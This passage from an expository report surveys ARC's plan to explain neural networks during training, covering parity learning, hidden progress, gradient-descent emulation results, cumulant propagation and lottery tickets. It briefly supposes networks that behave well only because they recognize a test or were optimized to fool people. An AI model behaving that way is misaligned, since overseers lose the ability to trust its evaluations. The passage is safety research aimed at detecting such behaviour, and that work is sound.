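where inputs that leave the neuron at zero count as 0. The correct answer is itself a product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ appears twice and cancels, since (+1)² = (−1)² = 1, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product grows to k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, and such a majority vote has a stronger correlation with a product of few bits than with a product of many. The relevant weights therefore have larger slopes. Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*, because mathematicians call the correlation of a function with a parity a Fourier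 coefficient.

With 51 bits, of which 4 are relevant, the slopes are about 0.0011 in size for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the rest. The relevant ones are sixteen times larger, but both are so small that it takes tens of millions of examples to tell them apart reliably. Someone with that many examples could identify the four bits before the first training step. This wouldn't show in the loss, because a single ReLU neuron can't compute the parity.

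Barak and colleagues also explained the sudden drop for a simplified network that multiplies k sums, each containing one relevant bit. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so growth accelerates. With three relevant bits and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight at time t equals 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, while the irrelevant weights stay the same. The output remains mostly noise until the relevant weights dominate their sums. Barak and colleagues proved that with many bits, such a network spends nearly all of its training with an error of about 49% or more.

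"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" measures how far the weights moved from their starting values in networks that couldn't be analyzed exactly. This distance rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when the same network was trained on random answers. The paper calls this *hidden progress*. Its proof for ordinary ReLU networks covers only starting weights of +1 and −1, and batches so large that one step is enough to reveal the relevant bits. The experiments also worked with other random starting weights and with batches of a single example. The Fourier gap is a plausible explanation for those cases, but nobody has proved it.

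So a step can be local and still not visibly change the loss. The exact loss does fall, since the slopes aren't zero, but too little to notice on a training curve. A search that keeps a partial explanation only if it visibly improves a prediction of the loss would be stuck for as long as the loss looks flat. An analyst therefore has to track the slopes and the movement of the weights, and the search would need a score sensitive enough to use that information.

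### The finished parity network

Hidden progress would be a much bigger problem for the argument if it led to networks that are hard to analyze. Barak and colleagues didn't test this, but there are good reasons to think that parity networks are not obscure. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, so specifying the relevant bits takes only about 14 bits of information. The remaining calculation is also simple. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a standard construction that needs only k + 1 ReLU neurons for k relevant bits. Each neuron adds up the relevant bits, and together the neurons turn that sum into the answer.

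A trained network will be messier, with small leftover weights on the irrelevant bits. An analyst who knows the relevant bits can still go through their eight combinations and estimate how much the leftover weights disturb each one. If the analyst doesn't know which bits are relevant, they can repeat this for all 19,600 possible sets, and the number of training steps needed grows in about the same way as the number of sets. Gradient descent has no shortcut for finding structure that gives no partial credit, so the analyst doesn't need one either. Parity therefore looks more like support for the argument than a counterexample, though settling the matter would take an actual mechanistic estimate for a trained parity network.

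### A program in the starting weights

Abbe and Sandon, who had proved that gradient descent fails on parities, also produced the strongest result against premise 1. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed that gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided it starts from the right network. This starting network is of reasonable size and doesn't depend on the function to be learned or the data.

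The construction turns the network into a computer that gradient descent operates. Some of the weights serve as memory. Other parts of the network read the memory and the current example, and calculate what the chosen learning algorithm would store next. Abbe and Sandon designed these parts so that training leaves them unchanged. Further parts produce gradients of exactly the right size on the memory weights, so that the next training step writes the new values. Training on each example therefore runs one round of the algorithm. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parities, including large ones that training from ordinary random weights has no realistic chance of learning. *On the universality of deep learning* also shows that the method works without infinitely exact arithmetic, tolerating errors in every weight at every step as long as they shrink in proportion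 to a fixed power of n.

Each of these steps is as local as any other training step. But here, following the slope executes the next instruction of a program, and the network's answers don't have to improve along the way. Gaussian elimination, for example, may have collected most of its equations and still be unable to predict anything. So locality alone doesn't limit gradient descent to structure it can build from small improvements.

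Someone could even use the construction to produce obscure networks deliberately. An efficient algorithm can learn a clear program, obfuscate it using random bits and then erase the original, and gradient descent would do the same from a suitable starting network. Christiano's reply about obfuscated circuits covers this case because the clear program appears during the run. His reply has more difficulty if gradient descent emulates a learning algorithm that never produces a clear program at any stage, but nobody has described such an algorithm.

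How much this matters for real training depends on where the starting weights come from. Shoshani and Shamir call such starting networks "contrived", and Abbe and Sandon accept that there may be no practical reason to use theirs. Somebody has to write the program and build it into the weights, because independent random weights are extraordinarily unlikely to contain it by chance. A fair comparison would also count the work of designing the starting network as part of the search, and would let the analyst inspect that network. Still, the result shows that premise 1 needs a condition on the starting weights. Random weights might contain simpler useful structure, which is a separate objection.

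### A program in the data

The program can also come from the training examples. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, start with all weights at zero and train on one example at a time, in a fixed order that repeats. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. Their result holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and even for a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier that only adds up weighted inputs.

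In a simplified version of the classifier's training rule, an example with input x and label y (+1 or −1) changes a weight w to w + yx if ywx is less than 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. Two examples can erase a stored value of −1 or +1. The first has x = 2 and y = +1. If w is −1, ywx = −2, so w rises by 2 to +1. If w is already +1, ywx = 2 and w doesn't change. The second example has x = 1 and y = −1, which lowers w from +1 to 0. Other short sequences copy a value or compute a NAND gate, and NAND gates are enough to build any circuit. Each pass through the examples runs the whole circuit once and feeds its output back in as the next input.

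Therefore, no efficient method can predict such a run in detail, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. Even deciding whether one particular weight ever becomes positive is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Those problems include deciding who wins a generalized form of chess.

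The theorem weakens the argument less than it seems to. Someone has to choose the examples and their order maliciously. With the support vector machine, the weights also end up close to a single best solution, and the elaborate computation happens in small movements around it. Most importantly, the theorem rules out a general shortcut for predicting a run without carrying it out, but the analyst in the argument can follow the entire run.

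### How much a single example can matter

Abbe and Sandon's emulation has another requirement besides the starting weights. It has to read individual examples, and averaging over many of them destroys the information. For a parity, the contributions of different examples to the slopes cancel almost completely, so the average over all possible inputs contains practically nothing about the relevant bits. Abbe and Sandon express this as a lower limit on the error rate, for a network trained with batches of m examples and noise of size σ:

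error ≥ 1/2 − (1/σ) × J × (1/m + cross-predictability)^(1/4).

Here J is the total size of the gradients that training would follow if all the labels were random. When the batches are huge and the cross-predictability is tiny, the last factor is close to zero, and the error stays near 1/2 whatever the starting weights are. With single examples, m = 1 and the limit is useless. A better proof couldn't fix this, because the paper's own construction succeeds in that case.

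Abbe, Kamath and colleagues later found that batch size matters only in relation to numerical precision. Changing one example in a batch of b changes the average slope by on the order of 1/b. If the computer rounds slopes more coarsely than that, the example's influence disappears. If it rounds more finely, a carefully designed network can recover the example. For slopes between −1 and 1, rounded to multiples of ρ, gradient descent can emulate any method that learns from examples if b is below 1/(8ρ). If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query method. Nobody has fully settled what happens between these two thresholds.

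With slopes rounded to multiples of 1/1,024, for example, emulation is possible for batches of fewer than 128 examples, and statistical query limits apply only to batches well above a million. For a batch of 4,096 examples, emulation requires rounding finer than 1/32,768, or about 16 bits of precision. Training runs commonly use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, though usually in formats that round large and small values differently, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, it would be hard to argue that rounding alone subjects ordinary training to statistical query limits. If the starting weights could be anything, premise 1 would need much coarser slopes or much larger batches than people typically use.

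### Which random starts are ordinary enough

In practice, then, most of the protection has to come from the starting weights, and the older theory does little to explain that protection. Statistical query limits show that every method fails to learn some parity. They don't explain why training fails on one fixed parity known in advance, such as the parity of all n bits. They also allow worst-case errors in the averages, whereas the errors from rounding and random batches aren't chosen to prevent learning.

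Shoshani and Shamir closed part of this gap. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, starting weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and steps with a little Gaussian noise. On their scale, a loss of 0 is worthless and −1 is perfect. They proved that for any fixed parity with enough relevant bits, the loss stays exponentially close to 0 unless the number of steps is exponentially large in k. The slopes are so small at almost all possible weights that training amounts to a random walk. The guarantee has loose constants and applies only with hundreds of relevant bits, although in experiments training fails with far fewer. It also relies on an especially simple loss and on the added noise, which keep the distribution of the weights symmetric enough for the proof.

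Whether gradient descent can learn the parity of all the bits efficiently depends on how the starting weights are chosen. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can if each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1, and that under one choice of loss it needs only a single step. The sum that a neuron computes from such weights determines how many input bits disagree in sign with their weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the product of all the bits, apart from a sign that is fixed for each neuron. So every neuron already contains the answer in a form that the last layer can extract. Adding small Gaussian noise to the weights, up to about 1/n in size, does not prevent this. With fully Gaussian weights, the simple relationship between the sum and the number of disagreements no longer holds, and learning takes exponentially long.

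Both results fit the same pattern: when gradient descent succeeds from random weights, the gradient contains a usable signal from the start, even if the loss doesn't visibly fall for a long time. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues measure how much the average initial gradient differs from the gradient for random labels, and prove that training with noisy steps fails if this difference is exponentially small. But which functions produce a usable signal depends on the distribution of the random weights, so "random" alone is too vague a condition.

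This picture may not hold for all ordinary training. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, stress that no theorem shows that statistical query limits apply to gradient descent with ordinary batches, and that for some problems these limits provably give the wrong complexity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise restricts them mainly to training that follows noisy averages over all inputs, because individual examples can carry exact information. Network size also matters. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) examines how width can substitute for precise gradients in learning parities, and finds that the variety of functions the neurons compute matters more than the number of neurons.

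Premise 1 is therefore most likely to hold for networks that start from generic random weights, train on data that nobody has designed to encode a program, and follow gradients too imprecise to reveal individual examples. Some of the proofs need only some of these conditions, and none covers a large modern network. Even under these conditions, "reachable by small steps" has to mean that the gradients contain a signal, and an analyst may have to detect it long before the loss changes.

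## Whether an explanation can be built up during training

An analyst who has to catch a faint signal in the gradients should start at the beginning of training and follow every step. ARC proposed searching for the explanation alongside the network in 2022, and its current plan still has this form. While gradient descent trains the network, a second program, the *explainer*, keeps an explanation of the network up to date:

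1. Training starts from random weights. The explanation is empty, because training hasn't added anything to explain yet.
2. Gradient descent takes one step.
3. The explainer compares the old weights with the new ones and looks for structure that the step added.
4. The explainer revises the explanation to fit the new weights.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training ends. An estimator then uses the final explanation to predict what the network will do.

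The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares building up an explanation during training to a proof by induction. The base case is explaining a network before training, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers part of it. The inductive step is a rule for revising the explanation after each training step. ARC doesn't have this rule yet and expects it to be much harder to find.

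An induction fails if one step fails. If the explainer misses some structure at step 10,000, every later revision starts from an incomplete explanation, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the explainer can catch up. But the formal version of the plan limits only the explainer's total computing time, so premises 2 and 3 don't have to hold at every step, as long as the difficult steps are rare enough. In a run of a million steps, the explainer could use as much computing time on one difficult revision as training uses on 10,000 steps, and the total would rise by only 1%.

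### An estimator with advice and a budget

In 2026 Christiano described the goal as a family of estimators, G_m(X|π). Here X is the quantity to be estimated, such as how often the network gives a wrong answer. The explanation π is advice to the estimator, and m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a network with a trillion weights, he hopes for a single π of about a trillion numbers that helps with all typical questions about it.

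An example from the Alignment Research Center shows what belongs in the advice π. A circuit reads 100 binary digits, but only the first 10 affect its output. By chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten digits. π should include the fact that only ten digits matter, because this is structure. The 49% has no reason behind it, so π should leave it out and the estimator can find it by checking all 1,024 combinations. If m allows only 512 checks, the estimator runs those and assumes that half of the remaining combinations give 1.

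The advice π has to help with many questions, because otherwise it could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network an extra input that determines the question, and draws this input at random after π is fixed. With enough possible questions, π is too short to list the answers. If someone instead picks the question deliberately, and it takes n bits to specify, the estimator may need another n bits of advice to answer it.

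If m counts runs of the network, the accuracy requirement is roughly

average of (G_m(X|π) − X)² ≤ (1/m) × average variance of the network's output,

where the averages are over random questions and random training runs. This is the error that sampling would have with m runs. For an output that is 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so a budget of 10,000 runs allows a typical error of 0.005.

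Meeting this requirement would not be enough to predict rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe occurs on one input in 10¹⁸ and the budget is a million runs, an estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, far below the limit of about 10⁻²⁴. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones, but the formal statement doesn't guarantee this.

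### Turning structure into advice

Before training, an estimator can treat the weights as independent random numbers. Training creates relations between the weights, and estimates that ignore these relations become inaccurate. If an estimator with advice still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the advice is missing some structure, but the comparison doesn't show which structure.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best guess in 2026 is that the explainer should describe structure by compressing the network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights, and the last 500 are copies of the first 500. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 32,000 bits, but a description that uses the copying needs little more than 16,000. Such a layer would be extremely unlikely if all 1,000 weights were drawn independently, but it is a typical result of drawing 500 weights at random and copying them. An estimator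 based on this second process will account for the relation between the two halves. ARC hopes to do the same for trained networks by finding a random process that would typically produce weights like the trained ones.

The shortest program that reproduces a model's weights may be of little use in explaining them. The center's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, with no examples from people. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the random numbers would reproduce all of its weights, but only by repeating the whole training run, leaving the analyst with the same unexplained weights. The center speculates that good advice might combine this program with a series of progressively longer and faster ones.

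Compressing the weights may also be the wrong goal. A network could begin by applying a one-way function, such as a hash function, to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output, which a short description of the weights wouldn't supply.

ARC has got furthest with a network that has one very wide hidden layer. Gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights, and the first layer keeps its random values. Before a final operation, the network computes

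f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + v₃h₃(x) + …,

where each h is the output of one hidden neuron and each v is a trained weight. ARC approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as advice. With ten inputs, the quadratic part fits in a table of 10 × 10 numbers, whether the network has a thousand hidden neurons or a million.

This advice is easy to revise. The first layer never changes, so each h has its own fixed polynomial. If a training step raises v₁ by 0.1, each coefficient of f changes by 0.1 times the matching coefficient of h₁. The explainer can add up these changes over all the neurons without running the network on any input. Premise 3 looks right in this case, because revising the explanation is the same kind of simple calculation as the training step.

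Getting from the coefficients to the network's average output is harder, because the estimator has to approximate an infinite sum. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for other cases. The problem is also harder if gradient descent trains the first layer too, because the neurons' polynomials then change at every step and the explainer can no longer just add up fixed contributions. ARC wants to find small examples that it can solve completely, and says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

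### Facts with no explanation inside the network

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had become very skeptical of it. His greatest worry, which he set out in 2025, was about facts that a network learns from its data. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American political history. No analysis of the weights will recover those reasons, so the explainer has to accept the pattern as a brute fact.

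But an explainer that may accept brute facts could also accept, without explanation, that the network behaves well whenever someone asks it to. It would then overlook a network that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts need an explanation.

At the time, ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano abandoned this view in 2026. He now expects everything that happens in a purely computational setting to have an explanation, including a chess game against a known program. Someone with the explanation should even be able to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a network's chance of winning. This goal replaces the old plan and is much more demanding, but it also makes failure easier to recognize, because ARC can't dismiss an unexplained result in such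 a setting as a brute fact. *Returning to ARC* gives another test of this kind that nobody can pass yet, which is to predict from a language model's weights how often it solves randomly generated math problems.

For real-world data, Christiano still accepts brute facts, but he wants the explainer to look for the simplest facts about the data from which it can deduce the network's behavior. One such fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which a tiny part of the network can store. "This network always behaves well" is about as complicated as the network itself when treated as a fact about the data, because stating it requires describing the network. A preference for simple facts therefore rules it out without a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable brute facts. But the preference helps only if the explainer can find the deduction from the simple facts to the behavior, which again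 depends on premise 3.

Using brute facts also requires the analyst to learn about the data from samples, a method the Alignment Research Center (ARC) otherwise distrusts. ARC justifies the exception by pointing out that training has optimized the network to look good to people, and may have optimized it to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the world in this way unless someone has deliberately tampered with the data. An analyst may therefore count how often users ask for help with homework, but should deduce the network's responses from its weights.

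Suppose a network's input follows a bell curve whose width is known but whose center isn't. An analyst can estimate the center from T samples and then calculate the network's average output from its weights. The squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Running the T samples through the network and averaging the outputs gives an error that shrinks at the same rate but is larger by a constant factor.

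Matolcsi raised a related problem about networks that use outside tools. If a network solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. ARC had answered that the explanation needs to include only what the network has learned about its tools. Matolcsi objected that this might explain only why the network predicts that it will succeed, and not why it does succeed. Christiano agrees that the aim is to explain the actual success. He would train the explainer to predict intermediate results, such as a calculator's outputs, so that it learns from data facts such as that the calculator is correct. He says that ARC has given this part of the plan less attention than the rest.

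### Explaining more than the network learned

A network may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. An explanation of the network's behavior would have to mention both facts, and by most standards it would be better if it derived them from gravity. Matolcsi feared that a score for explanations would reward this derivation, so the explainer would use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics.

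This would break premise 3 for a reason unrelated to obscure weights. Even if every training step were easy to follow, the explainer could fall behind by doing work that training never did. It could find unlimited work of this kind, and it might run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety.

One defense of the old plan was that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A network has a limited number of weights, and training divides them between memorized facts and general rules without human instruction. A well-designed score might lead the explainer to make the same choices. Skeptics replied that training uses capacity for whatever improves the network's performance, whereas an explanation must cover deceptive reasoning even where this doesn't help performance.

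Christiano's 2026 answer relies on the division between π and m. The advice π records the structure that training has built into the network, and nobody chooses it to explain a particular question. The estimator works on any further details a question depends on within its budget m. On this account, a connection between apples and the Moon that the network never learned doesn't belong in π.

This answer is less complete for facts about the outside world. Christiano wants the explainer to learn roughly the same facts as the network. He argues that an explainer that learns everything about the environment needed to predict the loss will learn at least everything the network could have learned. This protects against learning too little but sets no upper limit on what the explainer learns, and Matolcsi's example is about learning too much. Christiano acknowledges that someone still has to decide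 which facts about the data the explainer should model.

### What to explain first

Under the old plan, the explainer would get a fixed share of the computing time used for training. A score would measure how important it was to explain each part of the network's behavior, and the explainer would begin with the easiest and most important parts. Matolcsi thought choosing these parts was crucial but saw no good way to do it.

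A language model spends much of its training learning to predict the next word of ordinary text, before anyone gives it a particular task. The explainer would have to explain why these predictions are good, in a form that later helps explain how the network carries out an entirely different task. Matolcsi found it daunting to commit to such a general explanation.

ARC had considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a trusted program can tell whether an action is catastrophic, but is too slow to check every action of the network. An analyst could connect it to the network's output and treat the two as one system. The explainer would then only need to explain why this system almost never reports a catastrophe, by tracing that result back through the trusted program to the parts of the network that matter. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for how to do the tracing.

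Christiano responds to the objection by changing the plan so that it no longer needs a ranking. If the explainer accounts for all the structure that training adds, as training adds it, nobody has to say which parts are most important. Christiano admits that this change makes the research look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier problem of finding explanations at all. The new plan also has no obvious fallback, because an explainer that can't keep up with training would have to leave something out, and would again need a way to choose what.

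Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious version would work at close to zero. He was judging the plan as of early 2025, so his estimate doesn't directly apply to the new one. But the new plan depends even more on a rule for revising explanations, and ARC doesn't have one.

### Someone who has only the final weights

Even if the plan succeeds, it helps only people with access to the training run. Someone who downloads a finished network has the weights but not the training history, so the argument gives no reason to expect that they can explain the network. Obfuscated circuits are a reason to think that no general method could help them.

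This could also be a problem for the company that trained the network. Matolcsi imagined ARC finishing its method and offering it to an AI company that no longer trains networks from scratch and only continues training one it made years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new network.

The company could instead try to repeat the original run with the explainer attached. It would need the original program, the same examples in the same order and the same random numbers. Even then, small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can make a long run drift from the original. It might end with different weights, as the network with two weights does when it starts from a different point. The explanation would then fit the new network, so the company would have to use that network in place of the old one.

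Providing an explanation along with the weights solves only part of the problem, because the estimator may be unable to check it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a training method that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explainer has access to the search, so it can record in the explanation π that the network is a fluke. But it can't give a short proof of this, so the estimator has to assume it is true. If ARC required advice that the estimator could verify, it would allow the estimator to run longer by a factor equal to the size of the network. For a network with a trillion weights, each estimate could take a trillion times as long.

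ARC doesn't think verification is necessary when the people who use the explanation also ran the explainer. But an outside regulator or customer wouldn't have run it. They could compare some of the estimates with samples, which would expose large errors about common behavior but not errors about rare behavior.

### What saved checkpoints can show

Most people who study how networks develop use *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Checkpoints provide more information than the final weights alone, but less than a full record of training. If a run of a million steps has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an analyst can see in which interval a new ability appeared. To see how it appeared, the analyst has to repeat that interval, which is 0.1% of the run.

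Developmental interpretability, the study of networks through this kind of history, often finds that abilities arrive in stages. For example, small language models usually learn which words tend to follow each other before they learn to continue a repeated passage by copying from its earlier appearance. An analyst can study the first ability in an early checkpoint, before the second one develops. Stages are also consistent with the idea that the explainer may have to do much of its work in a few short periods of training.

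However, describing a stage is much easier than revising an explanation. Someone can tell that copying begins between two checkpoints just by testing the network at both. To revise an explanation, the explainer would have to identify which changes in the weights produced the copying and deduce from them how often the network copies correctly, and it can't do either by testing alone.

The parity experiments of Barak and colleagues are stronger evidence that training history contains useful information, because the weights' movement showed progress while the loss was still flat. But an analyst can probably find the relevant bits in the finished parity network too, so the history may only provide the same information earlier. ARC's plan requires cases where the history lets an analyst explain a network that would otherwise be too hard to analyze. A direct test would give one analyst the checkpoints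 and another only the final weights, allow both the same computing time, and compare their mechanistic estimates.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have mostly focused on what trained networks have learned, and the work of explaining how and why those mechanisms form is still largely open. Existing work makes it plausible that training history helps an analyst, but it doesn't yet show that an explainer could keep its explanation up to date throughout a whole training run.

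## What random starting weights add

ARC's explainer starts with an empty explanation, on the grounds that training hasn't added anything yet. But a network with a million 32-bit weights already contains 32 million random bits at that point, and training may leave many of them in place. According to *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an essay on what training selects, the weights of large networks change very little during training. If a weight starts at 0.4137 and ends at 0.4152, its first two digits still come from the random draw.

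A trained network might work partly because of something that was already in its random starting weights. An analyst who records only what each training step adds would miss it.

How serious this is depends on what the random weights do. They may be just noise, in which case the analyst only needs to know how such noise behaves. Or they may already contain parts that happen to be useful, which training then selects.

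### Random weights as background noise

A program that reproduces a long random string can't be much shorter than the string. But the Alignment Research Center points out that one sentence saying the string is random describes everything important about it. Similarly, the 32 million starting bits may need no explanation beyond the procedure for drawing them.

The recipe for the random weights is enough to predict a neuron's average output without inspecting the weights, because each neuron adds up many independent contributions. Suppose a ReLU network has 256 normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/256, a standard choice. The sum that reaches a neuron in the first hidden layer then has a variance close to 2 whichever weights are drawn, so the neuron's average output is about 0.56.

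In the next layer, by contrast, the average of a neuron's sum is itself a sum of 256 random weights, each multiplied by about 0.56. Its mean over all possible random networks is 0, but in any particular network it is typically about 0.8 above or below 0. To do better than guessing 0, an estimator has to use that network's actual weights. With one hidden layer this is easy, because the estimator can calculate each hidden neuron's average exactly and combine the averages using the next layer's weights.

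With more layers, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves, and they depend on each other. ARC handles this with *cumulant propagation*, which passes a statistical summary of the neurons from layer to layer without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the neurons' values depart from one. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough. In a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

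*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that this method is faster than sampling in wide networks of any fixed depth. To reach a squared error of about ε² in a network of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the method needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not the ReLU, and applies only when ε² is at most about 1/n².

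The paper also tests the method on random ReLU networks of width 256, against a reference value from about 17 billion samples. For the same amount of arithmetic, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center attributes to not having seriously tried to optimize it for hardware.

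The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In these tests, the last operation of a network with four hidden layers checks whether a value exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability that it does. Cumulant propagation used an amount of computation comparable to 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1 in 570,000. So at least in wide, shallow, random networks, an estimator can find how often a behavior occurs without observing an example of it.

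Depth is the main obstacle. The Alignment Research Center says its methods break down as networks get deeper, and it set up its estimation contest partly to find better ones. The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 deep, and the second uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, with entries closing on October 17, 2026. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a first-phase score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The contestant's entry ran each network on a fixed set of carefully placed inputs, which is a more sophisticated form of sampling rather than deduction from the weights. The result is self-reported and comes from a single entry, but it suggests that deduction doesn't yet clearly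 outperform sampling in deep networks.

ARC doesn't take this difficulty as a sign of hidden structure. According to its post *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an untrained network has no structure that anyone needs to point out, so the estimator needs no advice. A quantity can be laborious to calculate even when nothing is hidden. The post also describes estimates for other random problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a random logical formula. These estimates roughly match sampling, except for the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. The permanent is a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign.

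Training makes the method less reliable for a different reason. Cumulant propagation keeps only the low-order cumulants because the high-order ones are usually small in a random network, but training can make some of them important. ARC used its estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks. For trained networks, ARC suggests treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. If someone can separate the two, the methods for random networks would still handle the random part.

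### How random a random network is

Noise would be easiest to deal with if a random network's outputs were like independent coin flips. Knowing its output for one input would not help predict its output for another, and there would be no pattern to explain. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this is nearly true. They fix a set of inputs and study how the outputs are related across random draws of the weights.

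The answer depends on the operation between the layers. Suppose two inputs produce sums with a correlation of k at some layer. With the standard scaling of the weights, the correlation at the next layer is

new correlation = average of σ(z₁) × σ(z₂) / average of σ(z)²,

where σ is the operation, and z₁ and z₂ follow bell curves with correlation k. If k is 0, z₁ and z₂ are independent, and the top of the fraction becomes the square of σ's average. For the ReLU, which is never negative, that average is about 0.4, and the new correlation is about 0.32. Even completely unrelated inputs therefore start to look alike after one ReLU layer. If σ averages to zero, unrelated inputs stay unrelated.

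| Operation | Start | One layer later | Two layers later | Three layers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With the plain ReLU, the correlation keeps rising toward 1, but subtracting the ReLU's average makes it fall toward 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in wide networks the outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but the plain ReLU doesn't.

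Dunbar and Aaronson's analysis relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and for most operations the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. They cite earlier research suggesting that random ReLU networks tend to compute simple functions, while tanh networks tend to compute complicated ones. If so, a random ReLU network is more likely than a table of coin flips to follow a simple rule by accident, which matters for what training can pick out of the noise.

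### Lottery tickets

The best-known version of the idea that training picks from a pool is the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. In the experiment behind it, as a reader of *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes it, researchers train a network, keep only the largest weights (perhaps 10% or 1% of them), reset those to their original random values, and train this much smaller network by itself. The smaller network performs almost as well as the full one.

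The experiment shows only that the small network can learn the task when trained alone. Popular retellings make a stronger claim, that a random network already contains a subnetwork that is fairly good at the task, and that training strengthens it and suppresses the rest. If that were true, an analyst would have to search the random weights for this subnetwork before training began. Another reader of the essay points to a follow-up paper that argues that even the original hypothesis is wrong for large networks.

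Some subnetworks work without any training of their weights, and in 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues searched for them inside random networks. In a similar experiment mentioned in the discussion of the essay, researchers only chose which random weights to keep and which to set to zero. The resulting network correctly classified 65% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would give about 10%.

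Choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful search, so it would be misleading to say that these subnetworks were already sitting in the random weights. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to keep 100 weights out of 1,000, so the choice alone can supply up to 464 bits of selection. The essay gives an extreme example in which every pair of neurons has many parallel connections, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By deleting connections, someone can produce any total strength between any two neurons, and therefore any circuit with that many neurons. The resulting circuit comes entirely from the choice of deletions, because the original network contained nothing useful.

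Gradient descent also has no obvious way to find such subnetworks. Before the deletions, the neurons of a hidden dog detector receive signals from the whole network and don't respond to dogs. Strengthening them wouldn't lower the loss, so the slopes don't lead gradient descent to do it. The author finds it implausible that a random network contains a neuron that reliably detects dogs, though one that detects edges in an image is more likely. Readers objected that requiring a single neuron is too strict, since gradient descent could easily use a weighted combination of several neurons.

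The essay's own proposal is broader still. It treats the pool as the set of functions that a network can reach by small changes to its starting weights, all at once. The network with two weights from the beginning of this report shows how this works. It computes w₁ × w₂ × x and starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the weights,

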